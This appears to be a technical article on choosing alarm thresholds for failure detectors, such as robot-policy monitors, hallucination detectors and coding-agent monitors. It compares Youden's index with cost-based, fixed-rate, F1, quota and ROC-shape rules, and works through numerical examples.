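# Choosing a Decision Threshold for a Deployed Failure Detector: Youden's Index Compared with Other Rules

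## How a failure score becomes an alarm

A failure detector scores how likely another system's output, or its attempt at a task, is to fail. The score is a continuous number, and here a higher score means that failure is more likely. Stopping a robot or holding back an answer is a yes-or-no decision, so the designer has to pick a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Youden's index, written J, is a widely used criterion for picking one. It is the share of failures that raise an alarm minus the share of non-failures that raise one, and Youden's rule picks the threshold that maximizes this difference. Other rules cap the false alarms or weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of an interruption, and they can pick quite different thresholds for the same detector.

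### A robot and a question-answerer

A robot's policy is the trained network that turns camera images into movements. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as closing a box. Many current policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses this overlap in a monitor called STAC. Each time the policy replans, STAC samples a batch of plans and computes a statistical distance between it and the previous batch over the period both cover. The distance is small if the policy's plans consistently pass an obstacle on the left, and large if they keep switching between left and right, which Agia treats as a sign of coming failure.

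For a language model that answers questions, a failure is a hallucination, meaning a factually wrong answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) computes a score from the probabilities that the model gives to the pieces of text in its own answer, and treats the decision as a statistical hypothesis test. *HIVE* (2026) uses a second model, a verifier, and takes 1 − p₁ as the hallucination score, where p₁ is the probability that the verifier gives to the decision "1". Both methods produce one score per answer, so comparing that score with a threshold settles whether to raise an alarm. The robot's case is harder because it gets a new score at every step.

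Papers differ on whether a high or a low score indicates failure. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines a detector that flags an answer when the score is at or below the threshold, because a low score reflects low certainty. Reversing the score's sign makes such a detector match the convention used here.

### A table of 1,000 cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 finished cases, 100 were failures. At one threshold, the detector raises an alarm on 80 of the failures and on 90 of the other 900 cases.

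| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-failures | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that raise an alarm, here 80/100 = 0.80. It is called sensitivity in medicine and recall in information retrieval. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-failures that raise an alarm, here 90/900 = 0.10. One minus the FPR is the specificity, often called the true negative rate in robotics papers. The TPR and FPR together are this threshold's operating point.

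Accuracy is the share of cases the detector classifies correctly, (80 + 810)/1,000 = 0.89. A detector that never raised an alarm would reach 0.90 on the same cases, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when failures are rare. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, 80/170 or about 0.47, so slightly more than half of the alarms are false. Youden's J is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the TPR and the specificity, (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85.

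Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so a threshold that maximises one also maximises the other, and readers can convert published results between the two. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reports an average balanced accuracy of 0.72 for a robot failure detector across simulated and real tasks, which is equivalent to a J of 0.44. A detector that never raises an alarm has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a J of zero.

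The base rate is the share of all cases that are failures, here 10%. Now keep the detector and its threshold, hold the TPR at 0.80 and the FPR at 0.10, and change only how common failures are:

| Base rate | Failures per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 88.9% | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47.1% | 89.0% | 0.70 |
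| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 89.9% | 0.70 |

At a base rate of 1% there are about twelve false alarms for every real one, and J has not moved. The reason is in the definition: TPR looks only at failures and FPR only at non-failures, so neither depends on the mix. With π for the base rate, precision is

π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

and when π is small the second term of the denominator swamps the first. All of this assumes that the scores within each class stay as they were. If failures become rarer and also harder to recognise, the TPR falls and J falls with it.

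Test sets are often balanced, as in the top row of the table. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates on HaluEval, a benchmark with balanced classes, and points out that real-world distributions are skewed. If a team measured 89% precision on a balanced test set and then deployed the detector where one answer in a hundred is wrong, its precision would fall to 7.5% at the same threshold.

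Changing the threshold moves the operating point. At a very high threshold, the detector raises no alarms, so the TPR and FPR are both zero. At a very low one, it raises an alarm on everything, so both are one. The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR for all the thresholds in between. AUROC, the area under that curve, measures how well the scores rank failures above non-failures, without requiring a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting half.

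Ranking well is also different from being calibrated. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that about 80% of cases scoring 0.8 are failures. *HalluScan* (2026) measured both properties on 600 answers. A method labelled SemE had the smallest average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency (0.083, after a correction to its scores), but its AUROC was 0.527, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Another method, labelled SC, had a higher AUROC of 0.638 but a gap of 0.372. A threshold works on any score that ranks usefully, calibrated or not, though some rules for choosing the threshold need calibrated probabilities.

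### Where J comes from

Charles Sanders Peirce published the formula in *Science* in 1884, in a note on measuring the success of predictions. W. J. Youden proposed it again in 1950, in the journal *Cancer*, as an index for rating diagnostic tests, and it became known by his name in medicine. Meteorologists call it the Peirce skill score, the Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant or the true skill statistic. In machine learning it is also called informedness, and some psychologists write it as ΔP′. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value usually means that the labels are reversed.

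For each threshold t, let F₀(t) be the share of non-failures that score at or below t, and F₁(t) the share of failures that do. Then TPR is 1 − F₁(t), FPR is 1 − F₀(t), and J is F₀(t) − F₁(t), the vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. Youden's rule sets the threshold where this gap is largest. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, notes that the largest gap is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how far apart two samples are, provided that a higher score never makes failure less likely.

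Baranovski also interprets J using a randomly drawn pair of one failure and one non-failure. J is the probability that the threshold separates the pair correctly, with an alarm only for the failure, minus the probability that it separates them incorrectly, with an alarm only for the non-failure. In the table of 1,000 cases, these probabilities are 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, so J is again 0.70. If alarms are raised at random, regardless of the score, the two probabilities are equal and J is zero.

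### From many scores to one alarm

A robot's detector may produce dozens of scores in a rollout that has only one outcome, so a rule has to decide from the sequence of scores whether to raise an alarm. For example, six successive scores might be 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, with a threshold of 0.5.

The simplest rule takes the maximum score, so any crossing counts, and the alarm comes at step 2. This suits a system that acts on the first crossing. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) monitors software agents that write code, using small language models that read an agent's three most recent actions and their results. The monitor checks at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and one crossing permanently aborts the run. A run that would have succeeded is lost if its highest score reaches the threshold, so *StopLoss* sets the threshold using each run's highest score.

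Another rule raises the alarm only after m crossings in a row. With m = 3, the single 0.7 does not trigger the alarm, which comes at step 6. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) requires three consecutive frames, so that one noisy frame cannot trigger an alarm. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tried values of m from 3 to 13 on a robot detector, and AUROC rose from 0.888 to 0.930 over that range although the underlying signal was the same. Changing m therefore changes the detector, and a threshold chosen for one value of m does not carry over to another. A larger m can also delay the alarm, since at m = 13 no alarm can come before the thirteenth replanning step.

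STAC keeps a running sum of the scores. For the six scores, the sums are 0.2, 0.9, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, so a threshold of 2.0, which now applies to the sum instead of a single score, raises the alarm at step 5. A sum can detect mild but persistent trouble that no single score would reveal. STAC's distances are never negative, so the sum never falls and its final value is also its highest. Setting the threshold from the final sums of successful rollouts therefore also controls false alarms at every earlier step. However, because the sum grows with time, a slow but successful rollout can cross the threshold.

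Whichever threshold rule is used, the false positive rate (FPR) must be specified as per step or per rollout. Suppose each step of a successful rollout has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the other steps, and any alarm stops the robot. The chance of completing 50 steps without a false alarm is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so roughly 39% of successful 50-step rollouts contain a false alarm. Among 900 such rollouts, that is about 355 needless stops, even though the FPR is only 1% per step. Keeping the per-rollout FPR at 5% would require a per-step rate of about 0.1%.

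In practice, neighbouring frames look alike, so their scores are not independent and false crossings tend to cluster. The rollout-level false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from 1%, if all the false crossings fall in the same few rollouts, to 50%, if no two fall in the same rollout. If frames were independent, three consecutive false crossings would occur in fewer than one in 20,000 successful rollouts. Clustering makes such runs more common, which weakens the m-in-a-row rule, and measuring by how much requires data on whole rollouts.

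Rollout length can also inflate J, because successful rollouts often end early, while failed ones run to the time limit and give the detector more chances to raise an alarm. If successes take 30 steps and failures take 50, random alarms at 1% per step flag 26% of the successes and 39% of the failures, which gives a J of 0.13 even though the alarms are unrelated to failure. When testing ranking, Liang and colleagues guard against a similar effect by comparing moments at which the agents had spent similar amounts. They also include a baseline whose score is the number of steps so far, and its AUROC in that comparison stayed near chance, between 0.471 and 0.528.

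Agia and Zhang and colleagues both score whole rollouts. In Agia's scoring, a failed rollout is a true positive if the detector raises an alarm at any step, and a successful rollout is a true negative if the detector raises no alarm. The true positive rate (TPR) therefore counts an alarm one step before the robot drops the cup the same as one with half the task left, so both papers report timing separately.

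### Fitting, choosing, freezing, testing

Researchers usually use three separate sets of cases. They fit the detector on a training set, then score a second set with known outcomes, the calibration split, and use those scores to choose a threshold by their chosen rule. Despite its name, a calibration split has nothing to do with calibrated probabilities. They then apply the threshold once, unchanged, to held-out test cases. Choosing the threshold on the test cases would pick the value that happened to suit those cases, and the resulting TPR and FPR would make the detector look better than it is.

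*HIVE* follows this pattern for language-model answers, with 70% of the data for training, 10% for choosing the threshold and 20% for the test. Zhang and colleagues, who fix the robot's policy beforehand, use 10% of their rollouts, 1,203 in all, to choose m and the threshold together. They then fix both values and test them on the other 90%. They draw the 10% proportionally from eight test conditions and keep each rollout entirely in one set, because splitting it would put near-duplicate frames in both sets and make the test too easy. Since both sets have the same mix of conditions, the test measures how well the threshold works on more data of the same kind.

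In practice, thresholds are often set on data that is not independent of the detector's development. Ahmed and colleagues fit the weights of their alarm and set its threshold on the same episodes. A model tends to separate its own training episodes a little better than new ones, so false alarms on new episodes may exceed the intended share. Liang and colleagues set one of their thresholds on 90 successful runs from tasks they had also used for model selection, and they acknowledge that this is not an independent certification.

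Many of these teams set a threshold without using any failures. Agia takes the 95th percentile of the scores of successful rollouts, using 50 rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for a real one. Römer and colleagues use 20 and 10. This works because the FPR depends only on non-failures, so successes are enough to set a limit on false alarms. Agia proves that if new successes come from the same distribution as the old ones, the chance of a false alarm at any point in a rollout stays within the chosen limit. The proof does not cover how many failures the alarm will catch. The fixed-FPR rule, which takes the highest TPR available within a stated false-alarm limit, uses failures when they are available. Youden's rule always needs them, because J is the TPR minus the FPR and the TPR is measured on failures. On a physical robot, collecting each labelled failure may mean breaking an object or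 damaging a gripper.

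## What each threshold rule optimises

Raising a threshold removes some false alarms and adds some misses, so any rule for choosing a threshold implies how many false alarms one miss is worth. Youden's index has no explicit weights for the two errors, so the number it implies is easy to overlook, but we can derive it with a little calculus.

### The condition for the largest J

J at threshold t is F₀(t) − F₁(t), the gap between the cumulative curves of non-failures and failures. Let f₀ and f₁ be the slopes of those curves, which are the densities of the two groups. If the threshold rises slightly from t, the FPR falls at the rate f₀(t) and the TPR at the rate f₁(t), so J changes at the rate f₀(t) − f₁(t). Raising the threshold therefore increases J while non-failures are denser at t and lowers it once failures are denser, so the best threshold is where the two densities are equal.

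The slope of the ROC curve at t is the change in TPR divided by the change in FPR, or f₁(t)/f₀(t). Youden's threshold is therefore the point where the slope is 1 and the curve runs parallel to the chance diagonal. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) gives the full derivation and shows that the threshold is unique if f₁/f₀ rises steadily with the score. If it does not, for example because some failures score unusually low and others unusually high, the densities can cross more than once, and J has to be compared at each crossing.

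Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for non-failures and 2 for failures. The density ratio is exp(2t − 2), which equals 1 at t = 1, halfway between the means. At that threshold, the TPR is 84.1%, the FPR is 15.9% and J is 0.683. Among 10,000 cases with 100 failures, the detector catches 84 failures, misses 16 and raises 1,571 false alarms, or about 19 for every failure caught.

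### The cost ratio implied by J

Let M be the cost of a miss, A the cost of a false alarm and π the base rate, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost per case is

π·M·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·A·FPR.

If π·M equals (1 − π)·A, both can be written as k, and the expected cost becomes k(1 − TPR + FPR), which is k(1 − J). Only then does minimising the cost amount to maximising J. The condition rearranges to

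M/A = (1 − π)/π.

Youden's rule treats one miss as being as bad as 1 needless interruption when 50% of cases fail, 9 when 10% fail and 99 when 1% fail. A ratio of 99 may be far too low for a robot arm that could hit someone, and is probably too high for one that could drop a plastic cup.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) derives this for medical tests. It quotes Youden's original claim that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", and shows that the claim holds only at a base rate of 50%. J gives a percentage point of TPR the same weight as a percentage point of FPR, but at any other base rate the two points represent different numbers of cases. Among the 10,000 cases, a point of TPR is one failure and a point of FPR is 99 non-failures.

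Smits warns against using J by default because the relative weight it gives to misses and false positives changes with prevalence. Lung cancer is more common in men than in women, so J gives a missed tumour less relative weight in men, though an oncologist would hardly consider it less serious. Smits accepts that this change is reasonable in some settings. In screening for a rare disease, a positive result may mean only a visit to a doctor, so it makes sense to give misses a high relative weight. Where a disease is common and a positive result leads to an invasive procedure, false positives deserve more weight.

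If A = 1 and M = 10 in the example, false alarms at Youden's threshold cost 1,571 and misses cost 159, for a total of about 1,730. With no detector, the 100 failures would cost 1,000, so installing this detector at Youden's threshold is worse than leaving it out. If M = 99 instead, Youden's threshold is the best available, with a total cost of about 3,140 compared with 9,900 for no detector.

For other cost ratios, setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero gives

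f₁(t)/f₀(t) = (1 − π)·A / (π·M).

In the example the right-hand side is 9.9, so the best threshold rises from 1 to 2.15 and the total cost falls to 716. De Paula and colleagues also approximate the distance between this threshold and Youden's as the logarithm of the right-hand side divided by the slope of log(f₁/f₀) at Youden's threshold. Here that is 2.29/2, or 1.15, and the approximation is exact. A weaker detector has a shallower slope, so the same costs move its best threshold further. On data from SARS-CoV-2 antibody tests, de Paula and colleagues report that the cost-based threshold cut the estimated cost by up to 63% compared with Youden's. That is the largest reduction across the unequal settings they examined, so it doesn't indicate the typical reduction.

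The base rate in these formulas has to be the base rate in deployment. A calibration split balanced for convenience, with 50 successes and 50 failures, has a base rate of 50% by design, which may not match deployment.

### Youden's threshold on calibrated probabilities

If the score is a calibrated probability of failure, Youden's threshold is simply the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure at score t is

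π·f₁(t) / (π·f₁(t) + (1 − π)·f₀(t)),

and when the densities are equal they cancel, leaving π. At a base rate of 1%, Youden's rule therefore raises an alarm on any case with more than a 1% chance of failing. In other words, it flags every case that is riskier than average.

The familiar cut-off of 0.5 can also be a poor choice. If a detector is trained on equal numbers of failures and non-failures and is calibrated for that mix, 0.5 is its Youden threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula for converting the detector's probabilities to another base rate, assuming that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. The formula multiplies the odds of failure by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. At a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.5 from the balanced detector means a 1% chance of failure. If a miss is ten times as bad as a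 false alarm, the right cut-off for the balanced detector's scores at that base rate is about 0.91.

### Expected cost, accuracy and net benefit

The table applies the main rules to the same 10,000 cases, with a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 10. Its last column gives the miss cost at which each threshold would have minimised total cost.

| Rule | Threshold | TPR | FPR | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Implied miss cost |
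|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR of 90% | 0.72 | 90.0% | 23.6% | 10 | 2,339 | 2,439 | 174 |
| Youden | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 16 | 1,571 | 1,729 | 99 |
| FPR of 5% | 1.64 | 63.9% | 5.0% | 36 | 495 | 856 | 27 |
| Expected cost | 2.15 | 44.2% | 1.6% | 56 | 158 | 716 | 10 |
| FPR of 1% | 2.33 | 37.2% | 1.0% | 63 | 99 | 727 | 7.0 |
| Quota of 100 alarms | 2.46 | 32.1% | 0.7% | 68 | 68 | 747 | 5.3 |
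| F1 | 2.47 | 31.9% | 0.7% | 68 | 67 | 748 | 5.2 |
| Accuracy | 3.30 | 9.7% | 0.05% | 90 | 5 | 908 | 1 |
| No detector | – | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | – |

Metz (1978), in *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis*, used average cost to pick an operating point on the ROC curve. Elkan gives the version for calibrated probabilities. An alarm is worth raising when the expected cost of staying silent, p·M, is at least that of interrupting, (1 − p)·A. The threshold is therefore

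p = A/(A + M),

or 1/11 in the example. The base rate has dropped out of the formula because a calibrated probability already includes it.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known set of bank-loan data assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to accepting a bad one and 0 to either correct decision. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever applied, so refusing a good customer should cost the same as refusing a bad one. Giving a failure detector's correct alarms a cost of 0 can be the same mistake. If every alarm takes an operator one unit of time, a correct alarm costs 1, just as a false one does, and saves only 9 of the 10 that a miss would cost. The threshold then rises from 1/11 to 1/10.

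The usual objection to this rule is that nobody knows the costs, but a rough estimate works well in the example. If the true miss cost is 10, guessing 5 gives a total cost of 752 and guessing 20 gives 777. These guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, raise the total by 5% to 8%, while Youden's rule, wrong by a factor of about ten, more than doubles it. Smits argues that even a qualitative judgement of which error is worse will do. That is too little information when failures are rare, because "misses are worse" is compatible with any threshold below 3.30 in the example, including one that flags everything.

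Costs can also differ from case to case. Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has a tool that searches for the threshold that minimises a business cost the user specifies. Its documentation demonstrates the tool on card fraud, where the cost depends on the size of the transaction. If a detector's probabilities are calibrated, it can calculate the threshold A/(A + M) separately for each case, so an agent editing a production database would get a lower threshold than one editing a draft.

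Maximising accuracy is the special case M = A, with a threshold of 0.5 on calibrated probabilities. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms are built to maximise accuracy, so their yes-or-no outputs already reflect this choice. Maximising accuracy suits problems where the two errors are equally bad. In the example, this rule catches only 10 of the 100 failures, because it raises an alarm only when a case is more likely than not to fail.

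Two tests can also be equally accurate but make very different errors. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, compares two hypothetical tests on 1,200 patients, 200 of them ill. One makes 60 misses and 100 false alarms, and the other makes 120 misses and 40 false alarms. Both are 87% accurate, so the choice between them depends only on which error does more harm.

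Net benefit expresses expected cost in units of failures caught. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* credits the method to a 2006 paper by Vickers and Elkin in *Medical Decision Making* and defines net benefit as

π·TPR − (1 − π)·FPR·w,

where w is the odds at the threshold probability, the lowest probability of failure at which someone would want to intervene. For a threshold probability of 1/11, w is 0.1, which is A/M. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea back to Peirce, who subtracted the loss from false positives from the profit on true ones.

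The cost-based threshold has a net benefit of 0.0028, equivalent to catching 28 failures per 10,000 cases with no false alarms. Youden's threshold has a net benefit of −0.0073, which is worse than never raising an alarm, where net benefit is zero. Maximising net benefit gives the same threshold as minimising expected cost, because one is a rescaling of the other. The practical advantage of net benefit is the decision curve, which plots it over a range of threshold probabilities, alongside the results of always and never intervening. People who cannot agree on one cost ratio may still find that the same detector is best across the range they consider plausible. As *Decision curve analysis* explains, the threshold probability both classifies the cases and sets the weight on false positives, so using it directly as the cut-off requires calibrated scores. If the scores are uncalibrated, the designer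 can instead use the cut-off with the highest net benefit on the calibration split.

### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. It equals 2·TP/(2·TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the best threshold on calibrated probabilities is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. The highest F1 for the detector in the example is 0.321, so its best threshold is a probability of 0.161. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the best threshold never exceeds 0.5.

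Setting that threshold equal to A/(A + M) gives the implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm, M/A = (2 − F1)/F1. This ratio is 5.2 here, 1.5 for a detector whose best F1 is 0.8, and 19 for one whose best F1 is 0.1. The rule therefore weights misses more heavily for a worse detector, even though a failure does the same harm.

Lipton and colleagues show that if a detector gives every case the same score, expected F1 is highest when it flags everything, whatever the base rate. On the 10,000 cases, that would mean 9,900 false alarms. They also show that whether flagging a case maximises expected F1 can depend on the other cases in its batch. A case with a 0.1 probability of failure should be flagged if that is the highest probability in the batch. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same case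 should not be flagged.

F1 suits compiling a list, such as failures to study later, when the list should contain most of the failures and little else, and the number of ordinary cases left off does not matter. It is a poor guide for deciding when to interrupt live work, because it does not count the successes that were correctly left undisturbed.

### Fixed rates and alarm quotas

The fixed-FPR rule, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson rule, limits the FPR to at most α. When a higher score always means a higher density ratio, the lowest threshold that meets this limit catches at least as many failures as any other way of using the score within the limit. The designer doesn't need to know the base rate or the costs to find this threshold.

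The choice of α still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example, a 5% limit would be the best choice if a miss were 27 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 1% limit if it were 7 times as bad. The customary 5% is also less strict than it seems, since it allows 495 false alarms for 64 real ones. It is better to base α on the number of false alarms that people will tolerate. If operators can tolerate 100 in 10,000 cases, of which 9,900 are non-failures, α should be about 1%. The rule fits cases where that tolerance is a real constraint, or where a team has promised users a limit on interruptions.

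The opposite rule fixes the TPR and accepts whatever FPR follows. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, describe its use in tests meant to rule out cancer, where a typical choice is a sensitivity of 99% with a clinically acceptable specificity. The specificity condition matters because a TPR of 99% in the example requires a threshold of −0.33 and produces 6,216 false alarms. That threshold would minimise total cost only if a miss cost about 1,400. The rule is appropriate when a miss is close to intolerable and an alarm leads to a cheap second check.

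An alarm quota fixes the number of alarms by ranking cases by score and flagging the top k. Choosing the cut-off this way requires no labelled failures. With k = 100, the detector in the example catches 32 failures and raises 68 false alarms. Misses and false alarms are equal because there are also 100 true failures. Setting k to the true number of failures is known as prevalence matching. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12* compares it with four other criteria for mental-health questionnaires. A quota suits a review team with a fixed number of hours, provided that cases can wait until the ranking is complete. Its drawback is that the number of alarms stays at k whether the week brought 20 failures or 500. A detector that must raise alarms immediately has to estimate the cut-off from past scores, so the number of alarms will vary.

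### Rules based on the shape of the ROC curve

Some rules use only the TPR and FPR, as Youden's does, but combine them differently. One takes the point on the ROC curve closest to the top-left corner, (0,1), where there are no errors. It minimises

(1 − TPR)² + FPR².

Another rule maximises the product of sensitivity and specificity, TPR·(1 − FPR). Across random pairs of one failure and one non-failure, this product is the share in which the detector flags only the failure. J is that share minus the share in which the detector flags only the non-failure.

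Unal (2017), in *Defining an Optimal Cut-Point Value in ROC Analysis*, proposed a third, the index of union, which minimises

|TPR − AUROC| + |specificity − AUROC|.

If several thresholds tie, the rule selects the one with the smallest difference between sensitivity and specificity. When both rates are below the AUROC, the expression equals 2·AUROC − 1 − J, so minimising it also maximises J.

On the worked example, all three rules choose t = 1, so they have the same cost as Youden's index, about 1,730. Unal notes that the rules generally agree for normal distributions with equal spread. With skewed distributions, they choose different thresholds. For one weak detector with gamma-distributed scores, the thresholds were 1.12 for Youden, 1.35 for the product, 1.38 for the closest point and 1.42 for the index of union.

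Differentiating the formulas shows how these rules weight misses and false alarms. The closest-point rule picks the threshold where the ROC slope is FPR/(1 − TPR), so the larger error rate gets more weight. The product rule picks the threshold where the slope is TPR/(1 − FPR). Under both rules, the relative weight of the two errors depends on the detector's own performance. Perkins and Schisterman (2006) showed that, of the closest-point rule and Youden's J, only J minimises the overall misclassification rate for a given weighting of sensitivity and specificity.

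Youden's rule and the closest-point rule can give very different thresholds on real data. *Using ROC Curves to Choose Minimally Important Change Thresholds* used clinical trial data from a 24-point disability questionnaire to look for the smallest change in score that matters to patients. Youden's rule, which minimises the sum of the two error rates, gave a cut-off of 3 points, and the closest-point rule gave 5. According to the table in a *Correction* (2015), the 3-point cut-off has a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 59.0%, while the 5-point cut-off has a sensitivity of 65.6% and a specificity of 78.1%. The sensitivities differ by more than 20 percentage points, even though the paper concerns cases where sensitivity and specificity matter equally.

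The index of union can also favour a plainly worse threshold, as Unal points out. Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 and one threshold has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. A second threshold with a sensitivity of 0.82 and the same specificity is better, but the index selects the first because its sensitivity and specificity both equal the AUROC. Unal still recommends the index because its estimated threshold varied less between samples in simulations, but that is an advantage only if the threshold being estimated is a sensible one.

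These rules can summarise an ROC curve when there is no decision to make yet. Smits argues that no threshold is needed then and that the area under the curve is enough. Once alarms have consequences, it is hard to find a decision problem for which the closest point or the index of union is the natural choice.

### Two thresholds with a review zone

A detector with two thresholds can let low scores pass, raise an alarm on high ones and send those in between for review. *Cut-points and gray zones* (Hazan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses this approach for blood tests for Alzheimer's disease. The lower threshold is set for high sensitivity, for example 95%, and the upper one for high specificity. People whose results fall between the two may need a brain scan or a lumbar puncture. In one study the paper reviews, 13.5% to 41.0% of participants fell in this middle range, depending on how strict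 the thresholds were. In another, with sensitivity and specificity both set at 95%, the share was 13.0% to 22.9%.

In the worked example, setting both rates to 95% gives thresholds of 0.36 and 1.64. About 3,110 of the 10,000 cases fall between them and need review. The remaining errors are 5 misses and 495 false alarms, which cost 545 in total. Using two thresholds therefore costs less than using the single cost-based threshold only if each review costs less than about 0.055, or one-eighteenth of the cost of a false alarm.

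Setting the review zone by cost makes it much narrower. If a review costs R and always finds the right answer, then on calibrated probabilities, passing a case has the lowest expected cost when p is below R/M, and raising an alarm has the lowest when p is above 1 − R/A. With R = 0.5, the zone runs from 0.05 to 0.5 and contains about 380 cases. The total cost, including reviews, is 625, against 716 for the best single threshold. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are available when needed. Hazan and colleagues point out that even the confirmatory tests for Alzheimer's sometimes disagree, and that a shortage of scanners or staff would leave patients waiting. For a robot in mid-task, a review zone is useful only if the robot can pause safely until someone looks.

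### Comparing how often models fail

J has a much stronger claim when the aim is to measure failure rates and nobody will act on individual alarms. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider language models used as judges, which label other models' answers so that researchers can compare how often each model misbehaves. If a model's true failure rate is x, the share of its answers that the judge flags is

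y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x).

For two models whose true rates differ by Δx, the FPR terms cancel except where they multiply x, and the flagged shares differ by

Δy = (TPR − FPR)·Δx = J·Δx.

A judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 flags 13.5% of answers from a model that fails on 5% of them, and 17% from a model that fails on 10%. The gap between the flagged shares is 3.5 points, which is the true gap of 5 points multiplied by J (0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70). A larger J preserves more of the true gap, and Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge's threshold by maximising J. This choice doesn't require an estimate of how harmful a false alarm is relative to a missed failure, because a false alarm here doesn't interrupt anyone.

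A simulation of 100,000 contests tested the argument. Each contest had three judges with random TPRs and FPRs, and five models with true failure rates between 1% and 50%. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which orders judges the same way as J, found the one that ranked the models best in 75.2% of contests. Choosing by accuracy did so in 67.5%, and choosing by F1 in 61.7%. Both rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes half the judges worse than chance, so these percentages may not apply to a shortlist of competent judges. The result is also about choosing between judges, which is a different task from moving one judge's threshold.

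The argument has two limits. First, the derivation requires the judge to have the same TPR and FPR on both models. If one model's mistakes are harder to spot, the judge will flag too few of them and the comparison will favour that model. Second, a larger gap is easier to detect only if sampling noise does not grow with it. When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms, which add noise but no information.

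When the worked detector compares models with true failure rates of 1% and 2%, the expected gap between their flagged shares is 0.68 percentage points at Youden's threshold and 0.43 at the stricter threshold of 2.15. Yet the gap reaches two standard errors with about 9,600 answers per model at the stricter threshold, compared with about 24,000 at Youden's. For failure rates of 40% and 50%, Youden's threshold needs fewer answers, about 430 per model compared with 720.

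## Why a high AUROC does not guarantee accuracy at a threshold

Researchers usually compare failure detectors by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Cubing scores that lie between 0 and 1 keeps their order, so the AUROC stays the same. But a case that scored 0.7 now scores 0.34, so the detector no longer flags it at a threshold of 0.5.

A detector can rank episodes almost perfectly and still make avoidable errors at its threshold. Ahmed and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.00 for their monitor on Spatial, a set of simulated robot tasks, so almost every failed episode scored higher than almost every successful one. Yet at the threshold they had set, the monitor raised an alarm in 3% of successful episodes. AUROC and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. This happened for one robot detector when Zhang and colleagues required more consecutive threshold crossings before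 an alarm.

### AUROC as an average of J

J is the vertical gap between the ROC curve and the chance diagonal. The area under the diagonal is 1/2, so the area between the curve and the diagonal is AUROC − 1/2. That area is also the average gap as the FPR runs evenly from 0 to 1, which gives

AUROC = 1/2 + average J.

Baranovski proves that the average J is the same if the thresholds follow the distribution of all the scores, whatever the mix of failures and non-failures. This average gives equal weight to every share of cases flagged, whether the riskiest 1%, 50% or 99%. The detector in the earlier worked example has an AUROC of 0.921, so its average J is 0.421, well below the 0.683 it reaches at Youden's threshold.

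A deployed detector uses only one of the thresholds that the AUROC covers. If a team can investigate at most 1% of cases, the thresholds it might use carry 1% of the weight in the AUROC. The region under the ROC curve where the FPR is below 1% is 0.01 wide, so it adds at most 0.01 to the area. A detector could therefore catch no failures at an FPR below 1% and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

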